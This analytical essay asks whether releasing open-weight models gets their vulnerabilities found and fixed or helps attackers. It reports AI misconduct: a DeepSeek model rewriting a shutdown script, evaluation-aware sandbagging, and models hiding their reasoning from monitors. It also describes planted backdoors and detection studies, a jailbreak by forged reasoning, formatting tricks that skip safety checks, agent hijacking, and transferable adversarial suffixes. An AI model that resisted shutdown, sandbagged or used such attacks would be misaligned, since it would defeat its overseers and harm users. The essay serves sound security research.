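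By autumn the government had taken none of the strongest steps. Zhou wrote on 15 October that it had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, and was relying on purchasing bans, technical defences and support for American competitors (*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). In November the Commerce Department issued new rules to keep China from using advanced American chips and servers remotely (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). Those rules could make it harder for a Chinese company to train its next model, but they do not forbid anyone to publish one.

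A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), published on 20 November, makes the fullest case for action. The committee chairmen compared Chinese models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying after a 2012 warning from Congress because it was cheap and it worked. Removing it later took years and billions of dollars. The investigators found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. Their recommendations have headings such as building an American alternative, knowing what is running, sharing threat information and imposing costs on illicit extraction. These were proposals to Congress and the agencies, and at the start of December 2026 an American developer still needed no federal licence to post its weights.

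## What a vulnerability in a model is and what access reveals it

Whether limiting a model's release keeps people from finding its vulnerabilities depends on what counts as a vulnerability, and both sides of the dispute use the word loosely. In the argument over Claude Fable 5, Amazon's researchers found a bypass, which was a flaw in the model. The model then found flaws in other people's software, but these showed only how useful it was as a tool to defenders or attackers. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists an opt-in service that looks for such flaws in open-source software. The 2023 claims concern flaws in the model itself or in the software that runs it, and even in this narrower sense the word covers at least five things.

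### Five things people call a vulnerability

The most familiar kind of vulnerability is an ordinary bug in the software around the model, such as the program that loads the weights or the server that takes users' requests. Some older file formats for weights allow a file to run commands on the computer that opens it. A programmer can find such a bug by reading the code and fix it with a patch, so Casado's comparison with open-source software applies directly here. An attacker may also alter this code, which The Hacker News (2026) distinguished from tampering with the weights.

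A user may also be able to bypass a safeguard with the right prompt, whether the safeguard is a filter outside the model or a refusal that the developer trained into it. Anyone who can send prompts can look for such bypasses. Anthropic pays outsiders who find them, and hundreds have taken part. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company has since met its goal of building an in-house method that finds at least as much as all those participants together. Such prompts matter less with an open-weight model, because users can fine-tune refusals away. They can also trivially disable an outside filter, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

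An attacker can plant a hidden behaviour, or backdoor, in a model by adding examples to its training data. The model then behaves normally until a trigger, often a particular phrase, appears in the prompt. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, built small models that write ordinary code until the trigger appears, and then write code that contacts a different internet address from the one the user named. Several developers often modify and republish an open-weight model in turn, and any of them could plant a backdoor.

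Other failures are unintended. A model may serve some groups of people worse than others, or repeat private text that it memorised in training. An image model may learn to associate cows with grass because its training photographs showed them together. The cow example comes from *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. The report calls such shortcuts "natural Trojans" and warns that an attacker who discovers one can potentially exploit it like a planted trigger.

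Finally, a model may have a dangerous capability, such as enough knowledge of biology to help someone make a weapon. This is not a defect, because the model is doing what it learned to do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in the *International AI Safety Report* that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The safeguards made the capability harder to use but did not remove it. A tester who finds a dangerous capability before release gives the developer a reason to hold the model back, but the developer cannot fix it with a patch.

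Each item a developer can publish helps much more with some of these than with others. In the table, "use" means sending prompts and reading the answers, which a hosted model also allows.

| | Use | Source code | Weights | Training data | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in surrounding software | Exposes some bugs | Best source | Little help | No help | Shows how the parts connect |
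| Safeguard open to bypass | Exposes many bypasses | Shows how outside filters work | Let a program search for bypasses | Shows which refusals the developer trained | Shows what the developer already tested |
| Planted behaviour | Exposes it if a prompt happens to set it off | Helps only if someone altered the code | Sometimes reveal it, best beside a trusted earlier version | May contain the planted examples | Shows who trained the model, and on what |
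| Unintended failure | Shows that it happens and how often | Little help | Help locate it inside the model | Often shows the cause | Shows shortcuts in development |
| Dangerous capability | Exposes it unless the model refuses or underperforms | Little help | Allow fine-tuning that gets past refusals | Shows what the model could have learned | Gives the developer's own test results |

Source code is decisive only for finding bugs in the software around the model. Training data would help with finding most other flaws, but developers of open-weight models usually keep it private. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies in which outside researchers found hateful and child-abuse-related material in widely used public training datasets. Those researchers examined the data itself, so publishing a model's weights would not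 have helped them.

### Testing from outside and from inside

A tester with black-box access can send inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the internal activity they produce and the ability to fine-tune. Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers the code, data, documents and internal test results. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading closed models had little more than black-box access.

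A tester with black-box access, who can only send prompts and read the answers, can prove that a failure exists by finding a harmful answer, but finding none proves very little because the number of possible prompts is practically unlimited. White-box access, which includes the model's weights, makes the search more efficient. The tester can compute which small changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely and follow those changes toward a prompt that produces one. Fine-tuning the model can also bring out abilities that trained refusals had hidden.

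White-box access can sometimes supply evidence that a failure is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a model panders to its users' politics. An auditor who sees only the model's outputs can only compare its answers to users who call themselves conservative or liberal, but white-box access lets the auditor check whether the model's internal activity differs at all between the two groups. If it doesn't, the model has no basis for treating them differently.

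Casper and colleagues concede that black-box methods sometimes work as well as white-box ones against language models, and that prompts written by people are among the most effective attacks. White-box searches tend to find gibberish that no person would think of typing, so a careful tester would use both. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an audit needs, that it carries less risk than stronger forms of access, and that its results accurately show how the system would behave in practice. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because black-box access can be necessary for an audit without being enough. Neither argument shows that the whole public needs the weights, because a developer could give selected auditors private access.

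Black-box testing has become less reliable since then. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before release. Testers also rely on the reasoning that many models write out before answering, which is becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported a similar decline in how well monitors can follow GPT-6 Astra.

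White-box tools have improved. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from the description. A better reconstruction means the description contains more information about the activity. Researchers used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model's internal activity apparently represented its situation as a test, though its output did not mention this. The tool also helped automated auditors investigate a deliberately misaligned model, and they could succeed without seeing that model's training data. The training does not guarantee that a description is true, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods. Anthropic released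 versions of the tool for popular open models, and outsiders can use these versions only because the models' weights are public.

### The search for planted behaviours

Backdoors allow the most direct comparison of the two kinds of testing, because researchers can plant one and count how often a method finds it. A tester who doesn't know the trigger would have to guess it from an enormous number of possible phrases. Guessing is slightly easier than this suggests, because *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also set off the behaviour.

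Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) introduced a scanner that narrows the search for backdoor triggers in open-weight models. It gets a suspect model to repeat fragments of its training examples, looks for recurring strings, and ranks them by their effect on the model's output and internal attention. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoor produced a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models whose backdoor produced insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next.

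The scanner depends on the model having memorised its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that premise on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of the 512 texts the model produced unprompted related to the backdoor. A score based on the model's internal activity ranked that text second, between two meaningless strings of numbers, but an investigator would still have had to recognise it.

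A tester can find some backdoors by reading a model's weights without running it, but running the model caught more in Bulut's tests. Bulut subtracted the weights of a trusted base model from those of a fine-tuned copy, and a script listed the words that the change affected most. A language model then read the list along with a description of the fine-tuning's intended purpose, and flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. When it instead saw which words each model favoured on six sample tasks, none chosen to contain the trigger, it flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models. The gap was much wider for adapters, small add-ons that many people use in place of full fine-tuning. Reading the weights caught none of 48 adapter backdoors, while running the models caught 41.

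Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tried to recover the trigger itself. The method measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the model's response to each word or word fragment, then compares that with the same measurement in several clean fine-tuned copies. In one model, whose trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 candidates. It identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. It failed completely against an attacker who knew about it and trained the model to keep that measurement low without weakening the backdoor.

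These models were small, with well under a billion weights in the main experiments. Reese and colleagues concluded from several years of competitions that weight analysis works much less well on large models, and that searching for the trigger worked better but took far more computing power. Bulut's and Khilar's methods also require a trusted earlier version of the model, which someone who downloads an unknown developer's model may not have. Cryptographers have proved that for some kinds of network, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the weights will detect. Khilar notes that these proofs do not cover an attacker who can only poison the training data.

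### Tracing a behaviour to its source

The "features" that explain a model's behaviour can be words in the prompt or patterns inside the network. A tester can trace behaviour to words in the prompt without any code, by changing a word, comparing the answers and repeating. Tracing it to patterns inside the network requires the weights and the activity they produce. One claim in the 2023 dispute was that nobody can trace a model's behaviour to specific features without its source code. Outside access does leave much unexplained, but this is because the tester lacks the weights and the activity, not the source code.

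People who have a model's weights are still far from understanding them. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic researchers compared the task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years seeking a full account of models' mechanisms. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team had turned to work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, partly because of a growing need to investigate why current models misbehave. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues) explained that Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had made a similar change by December 2025.

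At least one researcher, Cammarata, still thinks that people can understand most of a network. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the evidence behind their long-held belief that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron responses in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight Chinese model, have one main job. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of the neurons it examined. The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. If it holds up, open weights will become much more useful to people looking for flaws.

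A tester can find a part of a network that reliably signals a behaviour without finding what causes it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German when a trigger appears. It found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Similarly, when Khilar restored the original value of every weight that the method had scanned, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

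### An example: worse code when a certain word appears

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a vulnerability in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. The security company gave the model 50 programming tasks under 121 variations of its instructions, five times each, and used a second language model to grade the code. The code was vulnerable in 19% of answers when nothing was added to the instructions, and in 27.2% when the instructions said it was for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

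A user of a hosted version could run the same experiment, but would need to consider whether chance could explain the results. Each variation produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the 19% rate. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers and the answers are independent, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in 30. CrowdStrike tried 121 variations, so the Tibet figure alone is weak evidence. It is more convincing alongside the significant effects that CrowdStrike reports for mentions of the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, because chance gaps would be no more likely for politically sensitive names than for others.

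The user would also have to rule out a general effect of wording. *The Language of Security* (2026) tested prompts with a single part of a sentence removed and concluded that phrasing affects the security of the resulting code. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) found that less clear prompts lead to more insecure code. The fair comparison for "based in Tibet" is therefore "based in the USA", one of CrowdStrike's variations, rather than a prompt with nothing added.

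Even a careful user could not tell whether the effect came from the model or from something the hosting company had added. CrowdStrike avoided this problem by running the published weights itself, which also helped to explain some refusals. When asked to write code for Falun Gong, the model refused 45% of the time, sometimes after drafting a detailed plan for the task. There was no outside filter, so the refusals had to come from the weights. Otherwise, CrowdStrike worked much as a black-box tester would, sending prompts and reading the answers.

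Someone who had only the source code could confirm that it contains no hand-written rule about Tibet, and nothing more.

A white-box tester could go further than CrowdStrike did. The tester could record the model's internal activity when the prompt mentions "Tibet" and when it mentions "the USA", find the patterns that differ, and suppress them one at a time to see whether the code improves. If it did, the tester would have located part of the mechanism. CrowdStrike also found that a smaller model, made by training one of Meta's Llama models on DeepSeek-R1's answers, often showed even stronger biases. A tester could run the same prompts through the original Llama. If the effect were missing there, the later training must have introduced it.

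None of this would reveal whether anyone intended the result. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, treats it as biased output. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested that training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line had taught it to associate these names with bad things, and that this affected its code. The training data could help settle the question. Examples that paired the names with insecure code would point to a backdoor, while purely political examples would point to a side effect. A tester with enough computing power could check by retraining a model without those examples. DeepSeek published the weights but not the training data, and CrowdStrike wrote that it lacked the information to say why the code got worse.

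## The argument that public release gets flaws found and fixed

CrowdStrike could tell the world about DeepSeek-R1's insecure code, but it could not mend the copies that people had already downloaded. Finding a flaw is one step and fixing it is another, and the claim that open release makes models safer depends on both. In full, the claim has four premises:

1. Outsiders will examine the model.
2. They will find flaws that the developer missed.
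3. They will report those flaws before anyone abuses them.
4. A repair will reach the people at risk.

A flaw has to pass all four steps before anyone is safer. If it had an 80% chance of passing each one, it would have about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of being repaired. The argument can therefore look fairly sound at every step even if most flaws would go unrepaired.

### Many eyes on open-source software

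The belief that outsiders will look for flaws and find them comes largely from the programmer Eric Raymond. In his essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), he tried to explain how scattered volunteers had built Linux, a working operating system. "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," he wrote, meaning that with enough testers and co-developers, someone will soon identify almost any problem and someone else will see how to fix it. But publishing code only permits people to look at it and doesn't guarantee that enough of them will.

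The standard counterexample is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, an open-source library that much of the web used to encrypt traffic. One feature let a computer check that a connection was alive by sending the server a short message, which the server would send back. The server didn't check that the message was as long as the sender claimed. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever came next in the server's memory, sometimes including passwords and encryption keys.

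The faulty OpenSSL code was public for more than two years before the flaw was disclosed in April 2014, by which time about half a million trusted websites were exposed. OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received roughly $2,000 a year in donations. Two teams found the flaw independently. Neel Mehta of Google found it while auditing the public source code. Engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it while improving a tool that tests software from outside, without needing the source code.

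The backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression program included in most versions of Linux, is harder to count for or against public release. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful work in late 2021, and by early 2023 the overstretched maintainer was sharing control of the project with Tan. In February 2024 Tan released a version that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on other people's machines. The malicious code was hidden in files that looked like test data. A script needed to activate it was in the release packages but not in the public repository, where a reviewer would normally look.

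Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor about a month later, after noticing that logging in to a test machine took half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ and raised the alarm before the backdoor reached the stable versions of the main Linux distributions. Openness had let a stranger take over the project, but it also let Freund, another outsider, investigate without asking permission. Anyone running the program could have noticed the delay, and Freund explained it by examining the program's internals.

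In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, examined whether openness should be expected to help defenders at all. He modeled a large program with many flaws, some easy to hit and some very hard. As testers find flaws and the owner repairs them, the failure rate after t hours of testing falls to roughly K/t, where K is a constant for that program.

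Suppose that hiding the source code makes every flaw λ times harder to find. In t hours, testers then find only as many flaws as they would in t/λ hours with the code public, so the failure rate for someone who could see the code would be K ÷ (t/λ), or λK/t. Attackers cannot see the code either, and they find the remaining flaws λ times more slowly. Their success rate is λK/t ÷ λ = K/t, the same as if the code were public, which means that under these ideal conditions openness helps attack and defence equally.

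Anderson meant this as a baseline. Openness helps one side more than the other when real conditions differ from his model, for instance if nobody tests for flaws or if the owner leaves known flaws unfixed.

### When AI systems joined the search

In 2026 the shortage of people willing to read code mattered much less than before. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from the public, to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. According to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026), the model found 6,202 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities within two months of being announced. Anthropic's own account, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes the scanning only as taking place over "the last few months" and gives 6,202 as the model's own estimate of how many serious flaws it had found.

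Outside security firms checked a sample, and a public dashboard on which Anthropic (2026) tracks the programme gives later totals.

| Stage | 22 May 2026, high and critical severity | 2 November 2026, all severities |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
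| Patched | 75 | 629 |

About 91% of the 1,752 candidate flaws checked by May were real, but only 1,094 (62%) were as serious as the model had rated them. At that rate, the 6,202 candidates would include nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

Maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws reported by May and 12% of all those reported by November. These shares probably understate the repairs, because many reports were recent and Anthropic thought in May that it was missing patches that maintainers had issued without announcing them. Of the November reports, 3,225 had gone to maintainers without an independent check, so some of them may have needed no patch. However, a patch counts as soon as the maintainer publishes it, even if no one has installed it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) adds that three of the November totals, including reports to maintainers, were lower than October's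 because many reported findings had turned out to be duplicates.

Some maintainers, already dealing with a flood of worthless AI-written bug reports, asked Anthropic to slow down. Paid teams that owned the code made repairs much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its open-source Firefox browser. Business customers of a separate Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because they were fixing their own code. The number of people available to make repairs mattered more than whether the code was public.

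All this strengthens the first two premises for source code. Anyone who can pay for the computing can now have a model read a program closely, including the open-source programs that load and run model weights. But the model that did the reading was closed, and the flaws were in ordinary software rather than in any model's weights.

Open-weight models are also used to find security flaws in software. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, says its GLM models have found more than 2,400, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Releasing such a model can increase the number of people looking for flaws in other software, but this benefit is separate from getting the model's own flaws fixed.

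### OpenAI's contest for gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI ran the most direct test of whether outsiders will examine a published model. On 5 August 2025 it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b. Infosecurity Magazine reported that OpenAI launched a contest the same day, with $500,000 in prizes, for finding flaws in the smaller model, which runs on an ordinary computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Entrants had three weeks to submit up to five distinct findings each, with reproducible experiments and a written account of their method.

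More than 5,900 people signed up for the challenge and over 600 entries made the ranking, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), a notice from a Munich research centre about one of its own teams. Large numbers of outsiders therefore looked for flaws, and they found things that OpenAI had not announced.

The Munich team, led by Shuo Chen, attacked the step in which the model reasons about whether a request is allowed before answering it. Adding a few formatting markers to a prompt could make the model skip that check. Their paper, *Bag of Tricks for Subverting Reasoning-based Safety Guardrails*, reported success rates above 90% on both downloaded copies and hosted services, so a contest without downloadable weights could have exposed this weakness.

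Much the same is true of Durner's finding in *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, which won an honourable mention. The model behaved inconsistently when it apparently recognised a test, which the judges called "evaluation-aware sandbagging" (sandbagging means deliberately underperforming). A tester can look for this by changing the prompt and comparing answers.

The weights mattered more in an entry by Charles Ye and Jasmine C., which Durner described after the contest's closing symposium. They added invented deliberations to the user's prompt, written as though the model were already reasoning about its own policy, for example that a user with a lucky coin may receive restricted information. The trick worked, which anyone could have discovered through a chat window. To find out why, Ye and Jasmine C. trained a classifier on the model's internal activity to recognise whether text came from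 the user or from the model's own reasoning. It classified the forged text as the model's reasoning. This explanation required the weights, and it suggests that training models to keep better track of who wrote what could fix the flaw. The same trick also worked on o4-mini, a hosted model whose weights nobody outside OpenAI could inspect.

It is unclear how much of the turnout was due to the weights, since a contest with no downloads had also drawn plenty of effort a few months earlier. Gray Swan (2025), a security company, ran it with the UK's AI Security Institute on 22 models whose names were hidden from contestants. In a month, contestants made 1.8 million attempts and broke the models 62,000 times, about once in every 29 tries, for $171,800 in prizes. Those totals count every successful attempt, so they can't be compared directly with OpenAI's distinct findings, but an invitation and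 prize money evidently attract testers to hosted models too. An earlier contest at DEF CON, a hackers' convention, used OLMo, an openly published model. Even there, the easiest way to take part was through a website, according to a contestant's account from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

OpenAI's contest also cannot show how many flaws remained. Weedon (2025) pointed out in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* that it rewarded "novel" vulnerabilities. Such a prize encourages people to find unusual failures and gives them less reason to measure how often familiar ones occur.

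### Government tests of Chinese open models

Governments have used open weights to examine models without an invitation from the developers. This is better evidence for the value of release than the work of testers OpenAI invited. Most of the American work comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department.

In September 2025 CAISI published tests of three DeepSeek models against four American ones. Some tests covered agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on leading American models, and in simulation they sent phishing emails and gave away users' passwords. When evaluators used a common trick for getting past refusals, the same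 DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that evaluators tested downloaded weights rather than DeepSeek's own service. Sending the same prompts to the hosted version would have shown DeepSeek the government's private test questions, and the company could have changed the model or its filters during testing. Weights on the evaluators' own servers stay the same and can be tested without anyone's permission.

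CAISI is independent of the developer but may not be neutral. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its results as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Because the weights are public, a sceptic can download the same models and try similar attacks, though some of CAISI's tests are private.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) supplied facts that the developer had left out. Z.ai had advertised the model's coding scores but reported no benchmark results for its hacking ability, its resistance to hijacking or its safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking but never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit step by step. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did. However, none of the publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it.

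The comparison of safeguards was slightly uneven. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' external filters switched on but GLM-5.2 without any, because someone running a private copy would normally use it that way. CAISI noted that people can strip the refusals out of an open-weight model, but it did not test such a version, so it did not use the main advantage that weights give a tester. A trustworthy hosted copy would therefore have been enough for most of its findings.

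The release of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was close to a natural experiment, because the company offered it as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published what they had learned since the hosted release in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, the model completed 17 of 32 steps on average and the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards never stopped it from attempting the attack.

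The main warning thus came from testing through hosted access, before the weights were due. But the hosting arrangements limited the evaluators to a selection of tests, and their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability relied on one benchmark with 41 tasks. UK AISI planned to test Kimi K3 on the same basis as other open models once the weights were out.

Some flaws appear more often in the bare model than in the hosted product. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, tested whether a DeepSeek model would tamper with a script meant to shut it down. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the model tried to rewrite the script in 40% of runs without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them. A tester limited to the hosted service would have seen only the 12% rate, although anyone who downloads the weights and adds no filters should expect a rate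 closer to 40%.

Outsiders also miss flaws, because a model's behaviour can depend on circumstances they do not think to vary. CAISI found that another Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, censored its answers heavily in Chinese but little in English, Spanish or Arabic, so an evaluation in English alone would have been misleading. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee found more generally that Chinese models can differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

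The first two premises therefore hold reasonably well for prominent models. People can usually find flaws with prompts alone. Access to the weights matters most when the developer is unwilling or untrustworthy, when filters outside the model hide its own behaviour, and when someone wants to know why a failure happens.

### Reporting a flaw before someone abuses it

Security researchers normally report a software flaw in private and give the owner time to fix it. They usually wait 90 days before publishing the details, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. On its dashboard, Anthropic publishes a hash for each flaw, which is a string of characters computed from the full report, and releases the report only when the waiting period ends. An attacker who sees only the hash learns nothing useful, and anyone can later check that the report matches it.

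Secrecy matters because attackers read disclosures too. In *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), Zakir Durumeric and colleagues examined network records and found no sign of attacks before the announcement, but attacks began within about a day of it. Two teams had found the flaw independently at nearly the same time, so attackers might have found it too.

Someone who finds a flaw in an open-weight model can still report it to the developer privately, but a waiting period before publication helps only if someone uses the time to protect users. The developer can prepare a new version, and the companies that host the model can add a filter. Neither changes the copies on other people's machines, which will be just as vulnerable when the ninety days end. The gpt-oss entrants published their methods, so would-be attackers could read about the weaknesses as easily as OpenAI could.

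Some findings have no obvious recipient at all. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Insurance Journal that giving the government early access to a model "isn't directly actionable like a traditional vulnerability disclosure". An ordinary report tells a vendor which line to change. A report that a model knows too much about hacking tells the government that there is a danger, but it does not come with a patch. (The June 2026 order also called for a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies would exchange such information.)

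Nobody has published a count of how often honest testers find a flaw in a model before attackers do. Large contests make it more likely that testers will find flaws first, but for models that premise is close to a guess.

### Repairing copies that nobody can recall

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the hosted model behind ChatGPT at the time. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month and which OpenAI could not have withdrawn in the same way. Every step in the argument for openness, from outside scrutiny to a fix for every user, happened with GPT-4o even though its weights were secret.

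A developer can publish a corrected version of an open-weight model, which can work nearly as well as a software patch when the flaw endangers the model's own users. If an agent is easy to hijack or writes insecure code, its users have good reason to switch. Some will be slow, as they are with software. About 3% of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular were still vulnerable to Heartbleed weeks after a patch was available. Switching models is also more work than installing a patch, since a new version may behave differently in many other ways and anyone who has fine-tuned the old one must repeat the training.

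Other flaws endanger people besides the user. If a model will help plan cyberattacks, someone with a copy may want that help and keep the flawed version. Releasing a corrected version, however good, does not remove that copy.

Supporters of open release find their best evidence on repair in the first kind of flaw, because people with the weights can fix it without waiting for the developer. When DeepSeek-R1 avoided subjects that the Chinese government censors, the American company Perplexity collected questions on about 300 of them, trained the model further to answer them, and published the result in February 2025 as R1 1776. Users of DeepSeek's hosted version could have reported the problem but not fixed it. However, Perplexity's repair did not change other copies of R1, and people with the weights can also train new faults into a model.

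In Anderson's model, the two effects of openness cancel only because owners fix the flaws that testers find. If nobody fixes the copies already in circulation, their flaws stay as numerous as on the first day, however long honest people test. Attackers who would succeed at a rate F with full access succeed at F/λ without it, so release makes them λ times faster. Defenders can still gain something, but only outside those copies.

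### What a finding is worth without a repair

Supporters of release can reply that finding a flaw is useful even if it is not fixed in every copy. Developers can avoid it in the next model, people who use the current one can take precautions, and those who defend other systems can prepare.

The forged-reasoning trick supports the first part of this reply. It worked on both gpt-oss-20b and o4-mini, so OpenAI learned something about a closed model from research on an open one. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1's release likewise made independent safety research possible on a model close to the best of its time. It is harder to establish whether developers then build better models. GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than the other Chinese open models that CAISI tested. This is consistent with developers learning from published attacks, but Z.ai may have had other reasons to improve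 the model. An attacker who learns of the same flaw can also exploit it in the old model immediately, before a new one is released.

Warnings to users can work sooner. The NTIA observed that people who build on a model choose better when they understand its limitations well. A company that reads CAISI's hijacking results can pick another model, or refuse to let its agent open attachments and send money. But the company has to hear about the results first. A provider of a hosted model can write to its customers, whereas nobody has a list of everyone running a downloaded copy.

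Specific findings are the most useful for defending other systems. Evaluators of Kimi K3 concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access, though they cautioned that their simulated network had no active defenders. Administrators can still respond to this finding by tightening access and monitoring, whichever model an attacker uses. But the evaluators learned this through hosted access, so the benefit did not depend on publishing the weights.

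The case for letting outsiders study models is therefore stronger than the case for making them wait until an irreversible release. The NTIA recommended in 2024 that the government define which models should undergo testing before their weights become widely available, with the results made public where possible. Some developers have since added their own delays. Z.ai announced in August 2026 that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety and security controls. DeepSeek's policy of 3 December requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for publishing its weights. If a tester finds a flaw between the two approvals, DeepSeek can still fix it before anyone can download the weights.

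## The argument that public release helps attackers

If researchers can download a model to look for its flaws, attackers can download it to exploit them. In 2023, opponents of open release worried about two dangers but seldom distinguished between them. Exploitation means using a flaw in a model against the people or systems that rely on it, for instance by hijacking a company's AI agent. Repurposing means adapting a model to a use its developer did not intend or tried to prevent, for instance by retraining an image model to make sexual pictures of real people. A company can protect itself from exploitation by switching to a more secure model, but this does not prevent repurposing, because the attacker chooses which model to adapt.

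### Rehearsing on an open copy

Someone who attacks a hosted model has to send every attempt through the company's servers, where staff can notice a pattern, close the account and block the technique. With a downloaded copy, an attacker can make thousands of attempts unobserved and study the model's internal activity to see which ones came close to working.

If the target runs the same published model, an attacker can rehearse the attack in private under nearly the same conditions. The attacker won't know what instructions or filters a company has added, but can test everything else. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that many applications now depend on a few open models, so one unresolved flaw can make all of those applications fail in related ways.

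Attackers can also rehearse on open models to attack models whose weights are secret. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used an automated search on small open models to find text that would make the models comply with harmful requests. They got one open model, Vicuna, to produce 99 of 100 harmful behaviours. The same method produced text that also worked on hosted models whose weights the researchers had never seen. These attacks succeeded up to 84% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% of the time against Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% of the time against Anthropic's Claude.

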